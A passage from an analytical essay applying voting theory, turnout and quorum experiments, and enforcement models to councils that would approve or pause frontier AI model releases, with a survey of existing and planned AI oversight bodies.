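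A post titled *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that these developers are naive. A developer's choice matters only if nobody else publishes, and the others' restraint is a sign that publication would be harmful. A rational developer would allow for this, just as a juror should allow for being pivotal. Bostrom and colleagues had made a similar point. In one version of their model, developers who could not communicate should publish only if their estimate of its value was above 0.54 when there were two of them, or above 1 when there were four. If the true value was −1, the threshold of 1 would reduce the chance that at least one of the four published from 50% to 9%.

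The objection weakens the curse, but the vote is still needed, which is also the post's conclusion. Suppose again that each of five developers has evidence that is right 70% of the time and that the two mistakes are equally bad. If the developers are naive, at least one of them publishes an unsafe model 83% of the time. In the symmetric equilibrium, rational developers each publish only 42% of the time when their evidence is reassuring, but an unsafe model is still published 49% of the time. With a majority vote, an unsafe model is published 16% of the time.

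*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues against a general rule of deferring to others, on the grounds that it would slow progress. It lists people who acted against prevailing opinion and did great good, among them Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, and argues that society already has plenty of ways to suppress dissent. It adds that where real caution is needed, as with weapons technology, the dangers are already well understood.

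Bostrom and colleagues had conceded much of this. In their 2013 paper, they call it embarrassing that the principle seems to tell Galileo to obey the Church. They reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that past societies may have been so hostile to independent action that the curse was a useful counterweight. Removing the curse would then be a mistake unless that hostility had also faded. They add in the 2013 paper that people may have been lucky, because bets on science and innovation tend to succeed or fail together, something like a single bet.

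The historical objection has some force against a council that reviews every AI model, since most releases are minor and many are useful. It is much weaker against a vote on publishing a frontier model's weights, because nobody can undo publication. Competing developers are also not much like Tubman. They act partly from self-interest, which the theoretical model leaves out and which gives them another reason to publish too soon.

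Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should vote. If only those able to act can vote, the voters are easy to identify, but a developer that stopped work on a dangerous technique for fear of the consequences would lose its vote, while those that carried on would keep theirs. Including outsiders corrects for this and gives the people affected a say. However, outsiders may need dangerous information to vote well, and sharing it widely could amount to the release they are voting on.

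### The bird flu papers

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity faced this problem in 2011, when the US government asked it whether *Science* and *Nature* should publish two submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu. The two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, a common stand-in for people in flu research. Board members could read the full manuscripts in confidence.

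The board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. It considered revised versions at a second meeting on 29 and 30 March 2012. According to the board's record, members voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper. The record also shows a vote of 12 to 6 for communicating the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper, after further changes to the text. Both papers appeared within three months.

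The board moved from unanimous opposition to unanimous support within a few months, which would be unlikely if its members had fixed preferences. The members had new evidence. Fouchier had made clear that the ferrets infected through the air had not died, and the board heard that knowing the mutations could help countries watch for dangerous strains. The options had also changed. Officials had found no workable way to give the full details only to the scientists who needed them, which ruled out the compromise the board had first favoured.

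Whether Fouchier's paper passed depended on the number of votes required. It received twelve of eighteen votes, exactly two thirds, so it passed under simple majority but would have failed under a four-fifths rule, which needs fifteen. Kawaoka's paper would have passed under any rule.

Michael Osterholm, a member who opposed the decision on Fouchier's paper, later complained in a letter to the National Institutes of Health that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce the result. The vote alone cannot show whether he was right, because eighteen people who hear the same one-sided set of speakers will make the same mistakes, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation.

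### Who controls the evidence

An AI developer has even more control over what a council sees, because it owns the model and usually runs the first tests. It can mislead the members without falsifying anything. Suppose it runs five independent tests, each right 70% of the time, and shows the council only the most reassuring result. An unsafe model has an 83% chance of passing at least one of the five. Members who took that result for an ordinary test would think an unsafe model had only a 30% chance of passing.

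Requiring developers to register their tests in advance and report every result would prevent this kind of selection. Letting outsiders do the testing is another safeguard. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has already evaluated models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

How much such testing would help a council depends on the terms. A developer could give evaluators access much like an employee's and let them publish their findings, but still keep the right to redact confidential information, delay publication or restrict the scope of their work.

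A delay in the evaluators' report matters most if the council votes before it arrives, because members then have only the developer's account. The council could avoid this by refusing to vote until it has the report. If the report is redacted, members could read the full text in confidence, as the biosecurity board did with the flu papers, if the developer agreed. A restricted scope is harder to deal with, because evaluators cannot report a danger they had no permission to look for.

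If all five members relied on one outside report, they would still share the same evidence, and since METR works with both companies, its blind spots could affect decisions about both companies' models. These drawbacks may be acceptable. If the report is right 90% of the time and every member follows it, the council is right 90% of the time, compared with 84% for five independent judgements that are each right 70% of the time. A second evaluator, with its own methods and its own access to the model, would help catch the remaining errors.

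## When taking part is costly

So far, every council member has voted, and voting has been no burden. On a real council, members would have to read test reports, send someone to meetings and perhaps sign confidentiality terms. If this is more trouble than voting is worth to them, some members will stay away, and the council can then reach the wrong result even though every ballot cast is honest.

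### What one vote is worth

Suppose that member 1 wants a pause and is deciding whether to take part. The other four will all vote, each is equally likely to favour either option, and a coin toss settles a tie. Member 1's vote matters only if the others split two against two, which has probability

$$\binom{4}{2}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^4 = \frac{6}{16} = 0.375.$$

If member 1 stays away in that case, the coin flip still results in a pause half the time, so its vote raises the chance of a pause by half of 0.375, or 0.1875. Taking part is worthwhile if it costs less than 18.75% of the value member 1 places on a pause. A consumer group that values a pause at $1 million could justify spending up to $187,500 to take part.

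On a body of fifteen, the other fourteen members split evenly with probability 0.209, so the limit falls to about 10.5%, or $105,000.

The rule for ties also affects who gains from voting. If a tie keeps the model off the market and the other four members all vote, a member who wants release gains 37.5% of its stake by voting, while a member who wants a pause gains nothing, because an even split among the others already produces a pause.

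### Which members would stay away

Nobody has measured the burden of sitting on an AI release council, so any forecast of who would drop out is inference. The developer has a lot of money at stake, and its engineers already know the model. The government evaluator already studies models as its job. The university laboratory would have to take researchers off other work, might sign terms that stop them publishing, and could lose funding or access to models if it annoyed the developer. The consumer group probably has few technical staff, and most of the benefit of its work goes to people who don't pay for it. The laboratory and the consumer group therefore seem most likely to stay away, and on this council both want a pause.

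Absences can feed on each other. Suppose that members 4 and 5 can take part for nothing and always do. Members 1, 2 and 3 each face a cost that only they know, equally likely to be anything from zero to the full value of a pause. A lone vote for a pause would lose by two to one, so member 1's vote helps only if at least one of its allies turns up. If each ally takes part with probability $a$, the vote is worth

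$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1-(1-a)^2\right) = a - \frac{a^2}{2}$$

of member 1's stake. That is also the probability that member 1's cost is low enough for it to take part, and it is always smaller than $a$. Each member is thus less willing to come than it expects its allies to be, and the only equilibrium is that none of the three comes. The council releases the model by two votes to nil.

If the highest possible cost were 55% of the value of a pause, there would be an equilibrium in which each of the three took part 90% of the time and the pause won 85% of the time. But all three staying away would still be an equilibrium.

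### The theory of turnout

Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal developed the general theory in two papers, published in 1983 and 1985. Economists had puzzled over why anyone votes in a national election, where one ballot almost never changes the result. Palfrey and Rosenthal replied that the chance of changing it depends on how many other people vote. If everybody else stayed at home, a single voter would decide the election, so universal abstention is not an equilibrium unless the cost of voting is very high. In *Communication Among Voters Benefits the Majority Party*, Palfrey and Pogorelskiy (2017) state that when all voters face the same cost, a voter is indifferent between voting and abstaining if the chance of making or breaking a tie is twice that cost, with the cost measured as a share of what the voter stands to gain.

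In the 1985 version, voters know only their own costs, and each votes if the cost is below some cut-off. Suppose each council member's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to 55% of its stake. In equilibrium, members 1, 2 and 3 each vote 56% of the time, and members 4 and 5 each vote 53%. The pause wins only 69% of the time, although three of the five members want it and nobody votes dishonestly.

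The theory usually predicts that supporters of the less popular option vote at a higher rate, which researchers call the underdog effect. The council is too small for this effect to appear when voting costs are moderate. If most members vote, a supporter of the pause faces a two-to-two split among the other four, while a supporter of release faces a three-to-one split and has less reason to vote. If costs range up to the full stake, fewer members vote and the underdog effect returns, with turnout of 33% among supporters of the pause and 36% among supporters of release.

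### Laboratory tests

Levine and Palfrey (2007) tested the theory in *The Paradox of Voter Participation?* with groups of 3, 9, 27 and 51. The larger side had either a bare majority or two thirds of the group. Participants earned 105 points if their side won, 55 for a tie and 5 if it lost, and those who abstained also earned a private bonus of up to 55 points. The council's figures use the same point scale.

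Turnout fell as groups grew, rose when the sides were nearly equal, and was higher on the smaller side. The theory predicts an exception to the last pattern only in groups of three, where turnout should be 64% on the larger side and 54% on the smaller. The theory also predicted the rates of upsets and close votes well. A straight line fitted to the predicted and observed rates has a slope of 1.03, where a perfect fit would give 1. People voted less than predicted in the smallest groups and more in the largest, which Levine and Palfrey explain by random mistakes that push turnout towards 50%.

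Casella, Guo and Jiang (2021), in *Cumulative Voting Increases Minority Turnout and Representation*, judge that such models predict small laboratory elections well but not turnout levels in large ones. Their success with small elections is encouraging for anyone who wants to apply them to a council.

Even in small groups, however, the predictions can be some way off. Kuo and Wang (2013), in *The Use of Strategy Methods in Experimental Pivotal-Voting Game*, repeated the nine-person version with 108 students in Taiwan. They asked participants to name, before each vote, the highest cost at which they would take part:

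| | Six against three | Five against four |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller side's turnout, predicted | 41.3% | 46.0% |
| Smaller side's turnout, observed | 51.5% | 59.4% |
| Larger side's turnout, predicted | 37.4% | 45.2% |
| Larger side's turnout, observed | 41.7% | 52.0% |
| Smaller side won or tied | 37.8% | 59.8% |

With ties included, the equilibrium predicts about 37% and 52% for the last row. Kuo and Wang compare that row with predictions of 15.1% and 27.0%, which count only outright wins, and conclude that upsets were far too common. The theory was therefore more accurate than they suggest. The result is still bad news for a council that relies on voluntary turnout, since an option that six of nine people opposed won or tied more than a third of the time.

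Other experiments contradict the underdog effect. In the 440 elections reported in *What makes voters turn out*, held in groups of nine, people were more willing to vote the further ahead they expected their side to be. Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg (2019), in *What are the best quorum rules?*, found something similar when each participant had a two-thirds chance of belonging to one side. In equilibrium, 72% of the likely majority and 85% of the likely minority would have voted, but the actual turnout was 66% and 31%.

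If council members behave like this, a group that expects to lose will stop coming instead of trying harder. Attendance may also decline over time. In a 1996 experiment by Arthur Schram and Joep Sonnemans, turnout in winner-take-all elections fell from about 50% at the start to about 25% by the twentieth election.

### Whether low turnout does any harm

Tilman Börgers argued in *Costly Voting* (2004) that low turnout can be good. Each person who votes makes it less likely that anyone else's vote will affect the result. Voters ignore this loss to others, so more of them vote than is best for the group.

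Suppose each of the five members is equally likely to want either option, and costs again range up to 55% of a member's stake. If voting is voluntary, members take part about 46% of the time, and the average member ends up better off by 5.9% of its stake than under a coin toss. Compulsory voting raises each member's chance of getting its way by 18.75 percentage points over a coin toss, but taking part costs an average of 27.5% of the stake, so members would be better off tossing the coin.

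Stefan Krasa and Mattias Polborn showed in 2009 that this conclusion can reverse when one option is known to be more popular. On the council, three members want a pause, and compulsory voting would raise its chance of winning from 69% to 100%. But it would also lower the whole council's total gain after costs from 2.28 to 1.63, counting each member's stake as 1.

That sum leaves out everyone who isn't on the council. If the public also benefits when the majority gets its way, compulsory participation is worthwhile once that benefit exceeds about 2.1 times one member's stake. The public benefit could easily be that large for a frontier model that millions of people will use.

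Making voting costly can also help a council take account of how strongly its members feel. In *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* (2015), Vijay Krishna and John Morgan proved that in large electorates, when voting is voluntary and costly, simple majority rule picks the option with the greater total value to voters. People with more at stake will go to more trouble to vote, so they turn out at a higher rate. Unlike storable votes, which have a similar aim, costly voting needs no special rules.

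In the earlier example, members 1, 2 and 3 would each gain 1 from a pause and members 4 and 5 would each gain 5 from release, but the pause wins if everyone votes. If each member's cost of taking part is equally likely to be anything from zero to 1, then in equilibrium members 4 and 5 take part 98% of the time, members 1, 2 and 3 take part only 15% of the time, and release wins 96% of the time.

Krishna and Morgan's theorem assumes that some voters have costs close to zero and that costs don't depend on which option a voter prefers. An AI council would probably fail the second condition. Turnout depends on a member's stake relative to its cost of voting, so a developer with spare engineers may outvote a consumer group that cares more. The theorem also doesn't cover supermajority rules, so a council that required a supermajority to release dangerous models could not rely on voting costs to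 show how much its members cared.

### Paying for information

A member can also turn up and vote without having studied the evidence. Suppose that all members want the right decision, that the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that a member who studies the tests judges correctly 70% of the time. A member who doesn't study can only guess. Studying then raises that member's accuracy by 20 percentage points, but this affects the result only when the others are evenly split:

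| Members, all of whom study | Chance that the majority is right | Most a member would pay to study, as a share of its stake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 20% |
| 3 | 78% | 8.4% |
| 5 | 84% | 5.3% |
| 15 | 95% | 1.2% |

A larger council is more accurate if every member studies the question, but each member has less reason to do so. On the council of five, one member's study is worth 5.3% of a stake to each of the five, or 26% in total. If the effort of studying is equivalent to losing 10% of a stake, the study is well worth doing for the group, but each member would rather leave it to the others.

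A member who hasn't studied should at least abstain. If three members study and the other two abstain, the council is right 78% of the time, compared with 72% if those two guess. *Information Aggregation and Turnout in Proportional Representation* (Herrera, Llorente-Saguer and McMurray, 2016) found that poorly informed participants did tend to abstain and leave the decision to people who knew more.

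But those participants had not chosen to be ill-informed. In *Ignorance and Bias in Collective Decisions*, Alexander Elbittar and colleagues let committee members buy information before they voted. Many voted without buying any, although in theory they should have abstained, and these people were also less likely to buy information in general. Council members may be even more likely to vote uninformed, since a delegate at a meeting about a frontier model may not want to admit that they haven't done the reading.

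### How a quorum can help a minority

A council worried about poor attendance might set a quorum, so that a vote counts only if enough members take part. Kirneva and Nuñez mention the US Senate, the House of Commons and the UN General Assembly as examples.

When a vote requires a quorum, opponents of a proposal can defeat it by staying away. Suppose members 1, 2 and 3 want to release a model, members 4 and 5 want a pause, and release requires that at least four members take part and most of them vote for it. If all five take part, release wins by three votes to two. If members 4 and 5 stay away, only three take part and the pause stands. Neither wants to take part alone, because a fourth participant would complete the quorum and release would pass.

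A quorum of three would prevent this boycott only if all three supporters of release attended. If one of them fell ill, members 4 and 5 could block the release again. Kirneva and Nuñez point out that a roll call also stops implementing majority rule once there is a quorum, because the minority can stay away.

Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues measured the effect with 216 students in Heidelberg, who voted in groups of nine on whether to keep the status quo. They compared ordinary majority voting with three kinds of quorum:

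- A *participation quorum* required at least four people to vote.
- An *approval quorum* required at least three votes for change.
- A *rejection quorum* kept the status quo if at least four people voted for it, even if more voted for change.

The participation quorum cut turnout among supporters of the status quo in every case, for example from 66% to 39% when they expected a clear majority. It was also the only one of the three that clearly increased outright boycotts, meaning that participants refused to vote at any cost. From the turnout figures, Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues worked out how often the status quo would win:

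| Supporters of the status quo | No quorum | Participation quorum | Approval quorum | Rejection quorum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 9 | 89% | 84% | 93% | 96% |
| 5 of 9 | 66% | 61% | 70% | 81% |
| 4 of 9 | 34% | 38% | 38% | 52% |
| 3 of 9 | 11% | 22% | 15% | 20% |

The participation quorum made the wrong result more likely in every row. It made the status quo less likely to win when most people wanted to keep it, and more likely to win when most wanted change. The approval quorum simply favoured the status quo by four points in every row.

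The evidence on approval quorums is less settled than this table suggests. In an earlier experiment by the same three researchers, reported in *Experimental evidence that quorum rules discourage turnout and promote election boycotts* (2015), both participation and approval quorums led to boycotts. The later experiment added a small reward for voting, to represent people who vote out of duty, and the boycotts under the approval quorum disappeared. Delegates whose job is to attend are probably more like the participants in the later experiment.

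With an approval quorum of three, the council would need votes from three of its five members to release a model, however many attended. An absence would then count as a vote for a pause. Opponents of release could not gain by staying away, and the effort of attending would fall mainly on supporters. That seems reasonable if a wrongful release is worse than a wrongful pause, but a developer could fairly object that members who never read the evidence would be helping to block its model.

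### Random confirmation with abstention

Kirneva and Nuñez's version of random confirmation lets members abstain and requires no quorum. If the vote is tied or nobody votes, a lottery with equal odds decides the outcome. Otherwise the confirmation stage works as before, except that the draw can pick members who abstained, silence counts as a refusal, and any lottery counts only the votes cast.

Suppose members 4 and 5 vote for release and the other three don't vote, so release is certain. If member 1 votes for a pause, release leads by two votes to one. The draw picks members 1, 2 and 3 one time in ten. All three refuse to confirm, and the lottery then gives a pause one chance in three. The chance of a pause is therefore 1 in 30, or 3.3%. If member 2 also votes for a pause, the vote is tied and the chance rises to 50%. If member 3 does too, a pause is certain.

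Every absent supporter of the majority's option can gain by voting, so no equilibrium gives the wrong result and a quorum isn't needed to prevent one. Kirneva and Nuñez add that the council doesn't need everyone to vote. If two members vote for a pause and nobody else votes, no single change can stop the pause from winning.

The proof assumes that voting is free. If voting has any cost, the two-vote outcome is no longer an equilibrium, because either voter could stay away and the other would still win. Member 4 would then want to vote for release and force a tie, which would bring back a second supporter of the pause, and so on. If every member faces the same known cost, and it is below half of each member's stake, no fixed list of who votes and who stays away is an equilibrium. The ordinary vote has the same problem.

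Random confirmation does little to reduce the resulting errors. It changes the council's result only when release leads by two votes to one, and then only one time in thirty. With costs of up to 55% of a stake, a pause would still win about 69% of the time.

Random confirmation does slightly better when one member's absence makes others more likely to stay away. Suppose members 4 and 5 always vote and the others' costs range up to the full value of a pause. Under an ordinary vote, members 1, 2 and 3 never take part. Under random confirmation, a lone vote is worth 3.3% of a stake, so a member whose cost is below that will vote whatever its allies do, which gives the others some reason to vote too. Each of the three then takes part one time in six, and the pause wins 5% of the time instead of never. An ordinary cost would just as easily outweigh the incentive to vote honestly under the original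 version, which is 2% on the council.

### Making it easier to take part

Payments to members can raise attendance much more. In the same example, suppose a payment lowers the highest cost of taking part from the full value of a pause to 55% of it. Under an ordinary vote, attendance by members 1, 2 and 3 can then rise from zero to 90%, although all three might still stay away because each expects the others to. Random confirmation rules out that second outcome, and the three take part 89% of the time in the only symmetric equilibrium.

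The payment must depend on taking part, since a salary that comes with the seat gives nobody a reason to attend. It should also come from an independent fund, perhaps financed by a levy on all developers. If the developer whose model was under review paid the laboratory's fee, the laboratory would have one more reason to please that developer. Money cannot fully make up for a damaged relationship, so paid members may still need a secret ballot.

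Shared technical staff would deal with the cost of studying the evidence. Five members who split the cost would together pay up to 26% of a stake for work that none of them would pay more than 5.3% for alone. A single team would have the same drawback as a single outside evaluator, so a sensible compromise might be to pay for two small teams that work separately.

Compulsory attendance, which seems the simplest remedy, can make the wrong unanimous vote an equilibrium again. When voting is voluntary and costly, member 1 would never join a unanimous vote for release that it opposes, because it could avoid the cost by staying at home. Once it has to attend and vote anyway, joining the others adds no further cost.

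Requiring members to vote may also change how they use their evidence. Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim (2014), in *Compulsory versus Voluntary Voting*, studied groups whose members all wanted the same thing but had different information. In theory, members who must vote may do best to vote against their evidence, while members who are free to abstain should follow their evidence whenever they vote. The experiment strongly supported both predictions.

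Compulsion also doesn't reliably make people study. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Does mandatory voting lead to more informed voting?* describes an experiment by Jacob Meyer and Lucas Rentschler, whose answer it gives as "it depends". A council could require members to attend but let them hand in a blank ballot, which would at least reduce guessing by members that hadn't read the evidence. Even this rule would be awkward to enforce, because the obvious penalty is to take away the seat, and a member that finds its seat a burden might be glad to lose it.

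Letting members talk beforehand takes almost no effort. Palfrey and Pogorelskiy had groups exchange messages before deciding whether to vote. This raised the majority's chance of winning in every version of the experiment, whether voting was cheap or expensive and whether the minority was large or small. When voting was cheap, messages that everyone could read reduced total turnout, while messages within each side increased it. Members 1, 2 and 3 would therefore benefit from conferring among themselves before the meeting, at least to make sure that all of them are coming.

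## Whether the vote binds the developer: existing and planned AI bodies

A developer may release a model that the body voted against, even if every member attended, studied the evidence and voted honestly. Implementation theory usually rules this out by assuming that the outcome the mechanism picks takes effect. That assumption does not hold for most of the bodies that now advise or oversee AI developers, because someone else makes the final decision.

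### What the existing bodies can do

In the table, "not stated" means that public descriptions of the body give no voting rule.

| Body | Who sits on it | Voting rule | Power over a release | Outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI leaders from several departments | Advisory, so its vote decides nothing | Recommends safeguards to the company's leadership | No |
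| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Four board members, as of September 2024 | Not stated | Can delay a release, along with the full board | Yes |
| Deployment Safety Board (former) | Leaders of OpenAI and Microsoft | Not stated | Approved either company's release of its most capable models | No |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees who may not directly hold company stock | Not stated | None directly, but elects most of the board | Yes |
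| Anthropic's founders' company | Seven co-founders | Holds 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters | None directly | No |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Outside experts | Majority of a panel, if it cannot agree | None over AI models, but can overrule Meta on individual posts | Yes |
| Stanford researchers' review board (proposed) | Several groups with a stake in AI | Not stated | Would advise on researchers' access | Yes |
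| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Undecided | Not stated | Undecided | Undecided |

OpenAI's advisory group has the least formal power, since the company's leaders can reject its recommendations. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company documents why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable. Having to write this justification makes it harder for the leaders to dismiss the group's advice.

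OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more authority. When Delaware's attorney general approved the company's restructuring in October 2025, the terms included the committee's power to halt a release. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) lists the committee's members as Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, who chairs it; Adam D'Angelo, the head of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive.

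With four members, the committee can split evenly, and the effect of a tie depends on the motion. If two members want to delay a model and two do not, a motion to delay fails under majority rule and the release goes ahead. If OpenAI needed the committee's approval for each release, the same split would stop the release. The 2024 announcement describes a power to delay releases, not a requirement that the committee approve them, so a tie would probably favour release. The committee also relies on briefings from the company's leaders, who want to launch the product.

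OpenAI described the Deployment Safety Board in 2023 as a joint board with Microsoft that had to approve either company's deployment of models above a certain level of capability, such as GPT-4. If both companies had to agree, each could block the other. Maskin and Sjostrom's two-person result shows that two-member bodies of this kind are especially hard to design well.

In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the board had reviewed it. Microsoft at first denied this to *The New York Times* in 2024, then confirmed it. This is the board's best-known failure, and it was unrelated to the voting rule. If developers choose which models to submit, even a perfectly designed body may have no influence on the rest.

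Anthropic separates the power to elect directors from most other shareholder powers. *Fortune* reported in October 2026, from the company's filing to go public, that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. The seven founders' company holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The founders lose that control if fewer than three of them remain in the company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

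On any question that shareholders settle by simple majority, the founders' company is a dictator in Xiong's sense, because no other shareholder can be pivotal. The arrangement therefore has no wrong equilibrium of the kind the council can have, as long as the founders agree among themselves. The trust cannot vote on a model, but directors it selects could stop a release or replace the managers who insisted on one.

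Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, has the clearest rules. Under its charter, a panel tries to reach consensus and otherwise decides by majority. Meta must carry out the decision unless doing so could break the law, but the board's wider policy recommendations aren't binding.

In 2023, the board issued a binding ruling that Meta should take down a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened opponents with violence. Meta removed the video but refused the board's recommendation to suspend his accounts for six months. Meta's record on binding decisions is only weak evidence that an AI developer would obey a council, because a ruling on a frontier model would cost the developer far more than removing a video.

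In a 2022 essay on norms for releasing foundation models, which are large models that other developers can adapt to many uses, Percy Liang and colleagues at Stanford proposed a narrower body. Researchers would apply for access to a model, a review board would assess their plans and make a recommendation, and the developer would make the final decision. Liang and colleagues proposed the board mainly to help outsiders study models that companies kept private, not to stop commercial launches.

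### The planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that could have more influence. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. No launch had been reported by early December.

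Nobody has been publicly appointed to run it. An article by 李 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, lists people the planners have discussed for senior posts. They include the former US secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, the former White House science adviser Arati Prabhakar, and Beth Barnes, who founded METR. The planners had not yet approached some of the people on the list, and had not decided who could become a member.

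The companies have not published a voting rule for the body, and its planned functions do not include a vote on each model. It would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, and certify auditors. The planners have not decided whether the body should run tests itself, partly because the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this work.

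Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies took FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms, as their model, but had not set out what enforcement powers the new body would have. FINRA's power depends on the law, which requires most US firms that trade securities for the public to belong to it, so a firm that quits has to give up much of its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA. A purely private body for AI would have neither compulsory membership nor government supervision.

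The White House has a separate arrangement. In September 2026 six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described as voluntary. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the deadlines they have since accepted:

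- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the government task force that agreed these dates with the companies. The commitments give neither the task force nor the auditors a vote on releases. They also set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, so a company could meet every date and release a model before its auditor had reported on it.

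A proposal from OpenAI would give the industry as a whole more say in the decision. According to The Next Web, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested on 30 November that AI labs agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and that a lab show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Somebody would have to judge whether the safeguards were adequate. If each lab judged its own, it would still decide its own releases, as it does now. If the labs judged one another's, they would need a voting rule and a way to enforce the result.

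### A developer that can leave

Matthew Jackson and Thomas Palfrey studied the enforcement problem in *Voluntary Implementation* (2001). They asked which rules a designer can implement when members may refuse the outcome. Their approach adds one more step to the usual theory. The mechanism picks an outcome $x$, and a second function $h(x, R)$ gives what actually happens at preference profile $R$ after anyone who wants to refuse has done so. Full implementation now requires every equilibrium to satisfy

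$$h(g(m), R) = f(R).$$

Suppose the council chooses among a pause, a staged release and a full release. The developer values them at 0, 6 and 10. It can also leave the council and release the model to everyone, which is worth 10 minus whatever it loses by leaving. It might lose government contracts, pay higher insurance premiums or lose staff who object. Members 1, 2 and 3 like a pause best and a full release least.

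| Cost of leaving | Value of leaving | Results the developer accepts | Best result members 1, 2 and 3 can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | full release | full release |
| 5 | 5 | staged or full release | staged release |
| 11 | −1 | all three | pause |

If the cost is 5, the developer responds to a vote for a pause by leaving and releasing the model fully. Members 1, 2 and 3 would do better to vote for a staged release, which the developer accepts. No outcome $x$ makes $h(x, R)$ a pause, so no mechanism, including Maskin's, can get them a pause at this profile.

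The developer's threat to leave can work even if it never does. If the council's members know what the developer will accept, they vote for a staged release, the developer complies, and the council builds a long record of compliance. That record may mean that the council has authority, or that it never asks for anything the developer would refuse. An observer could tell which only by knowing whether the council had ever imposed a decision that went against the developer's interests.

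Because the developer can leave, the strength of its preference can also affect the result, which is impossible in an ordinary mechanism. If leaving lowers the developer's payoff by 5, it obeys a pause when it values a full release at 4, but not when it values one at 10. Storable votes and costly participation also give more weight to members who care more, but here only the developer gains this influence, since the consumer group cannot take back a release by leaving.

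The redesigned votes also work less well if the developer might ignore them. If it would obey a pause only half the time, random confirmation gives a lone dissenter a 1% chance of causing a pause instead of 2%. If it would never obey, the vote changes nothing, and members have no reason to vote honestly or even to attend.

### Why a developer might join and then leave

A developer may join sincerely and still break its promise later. Suppose membership is worth 3 to it for each model the council reviews, because customers trust the council's approval. The developer expects the council to pause one model in five. It would lose 10 from each pause, or 2 per model on average, so it expects a net gain of 1 per model from joining.

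If the council then votes for a pause, the developer would gain 10 at once by releasing the model anyway, but would lose the net gain of 1 on each future model. It should therefore obey only if it expects the arrangement to last for more than ten further models. For a company that releases four frontier models a year, that means more than two and a half years, or longer if it values later gains less. Companies that expect AI to transform their industry before then may not see those gains as reason enough to obey.

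A deposit could remove the developer's incentive to defy a vote. A developer that places 10 with an independent trustee when it joins, and loses the money if it defies a vote, gains nothing by releasing the model and still loses the future benefits. Joining remains attractive because a developer that obeys gets the deposit back. The difficulty is that the deposit has to match what the developer would gain by defying the council, which for a leading model could be hundreds of millions of dollars.

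The law could also raise the cost of ignoring the council's vote. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation if they do not follow it. A developer could write into its framework that it will obey the council, which would turn a private promise into a legal duty. But if it stood to gain $100 million from a release, a single penalty would remove at most 1% of the gain.

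### Why advice alone may be worthless

If no one can force the developer to obey the council, the council might still advise it, but members of an advisory body may have reason to conceal what they know. *Referenda and Partial Commitment in Policy-Making* (Heese 2026) gives an example that applies easily to AI.

Suppose the developer initially puts the odds that its model is safe at 9 to 1, while each adviser puts them at 1 to 2. Each adviser privately sees one test result. A reassuring result triples the odds, and a worrying one divides them by three. Everyone wants to release the model if it is more likely safe than not.

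An adviser's report matters only if the developer would release the model after a reassuring report and pause it after a worrying one. This requires the other advisers' evidence to have divided the odds that the model is safe by more than 3 and by no more than 27. An adviser that takes this into account starts with odds of 1 to 2 and lowers them to below 1 to 6. A reassuring result from its own test raises the odds, but they stay below 1 to 2, so the adviser still thinks the model is probably dangerous and reports a worrying result.

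All the advisers reason this way, so in trying to correct the developer's optimism, they all send the same report whatever they have seen. The developer learns nothing from the reports, even when the advisers have evidence that might have changed its mind, and releases the model.

Real advisers can show their test results instead of just voting yes or no, which makes concealment harder. OpenAI's advisory group is made up of the company's leaders, whose starting beliefs are probably closer to those of the people they advise. The example applies better to a body of outside critics that reports only a tally.

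### Deciding only about the extreme option

Heese's main result is that a vote can be informative if it binds the decision-maker even a little. In the model, a decision-maker chooses a level of activity from 0 to 1, which here could be how widely to release an AI system. Many people, each with some private evidence, vote yes or no. The tally determines which levels are allowed, and the decision-maker sees the tally before picking one of them.

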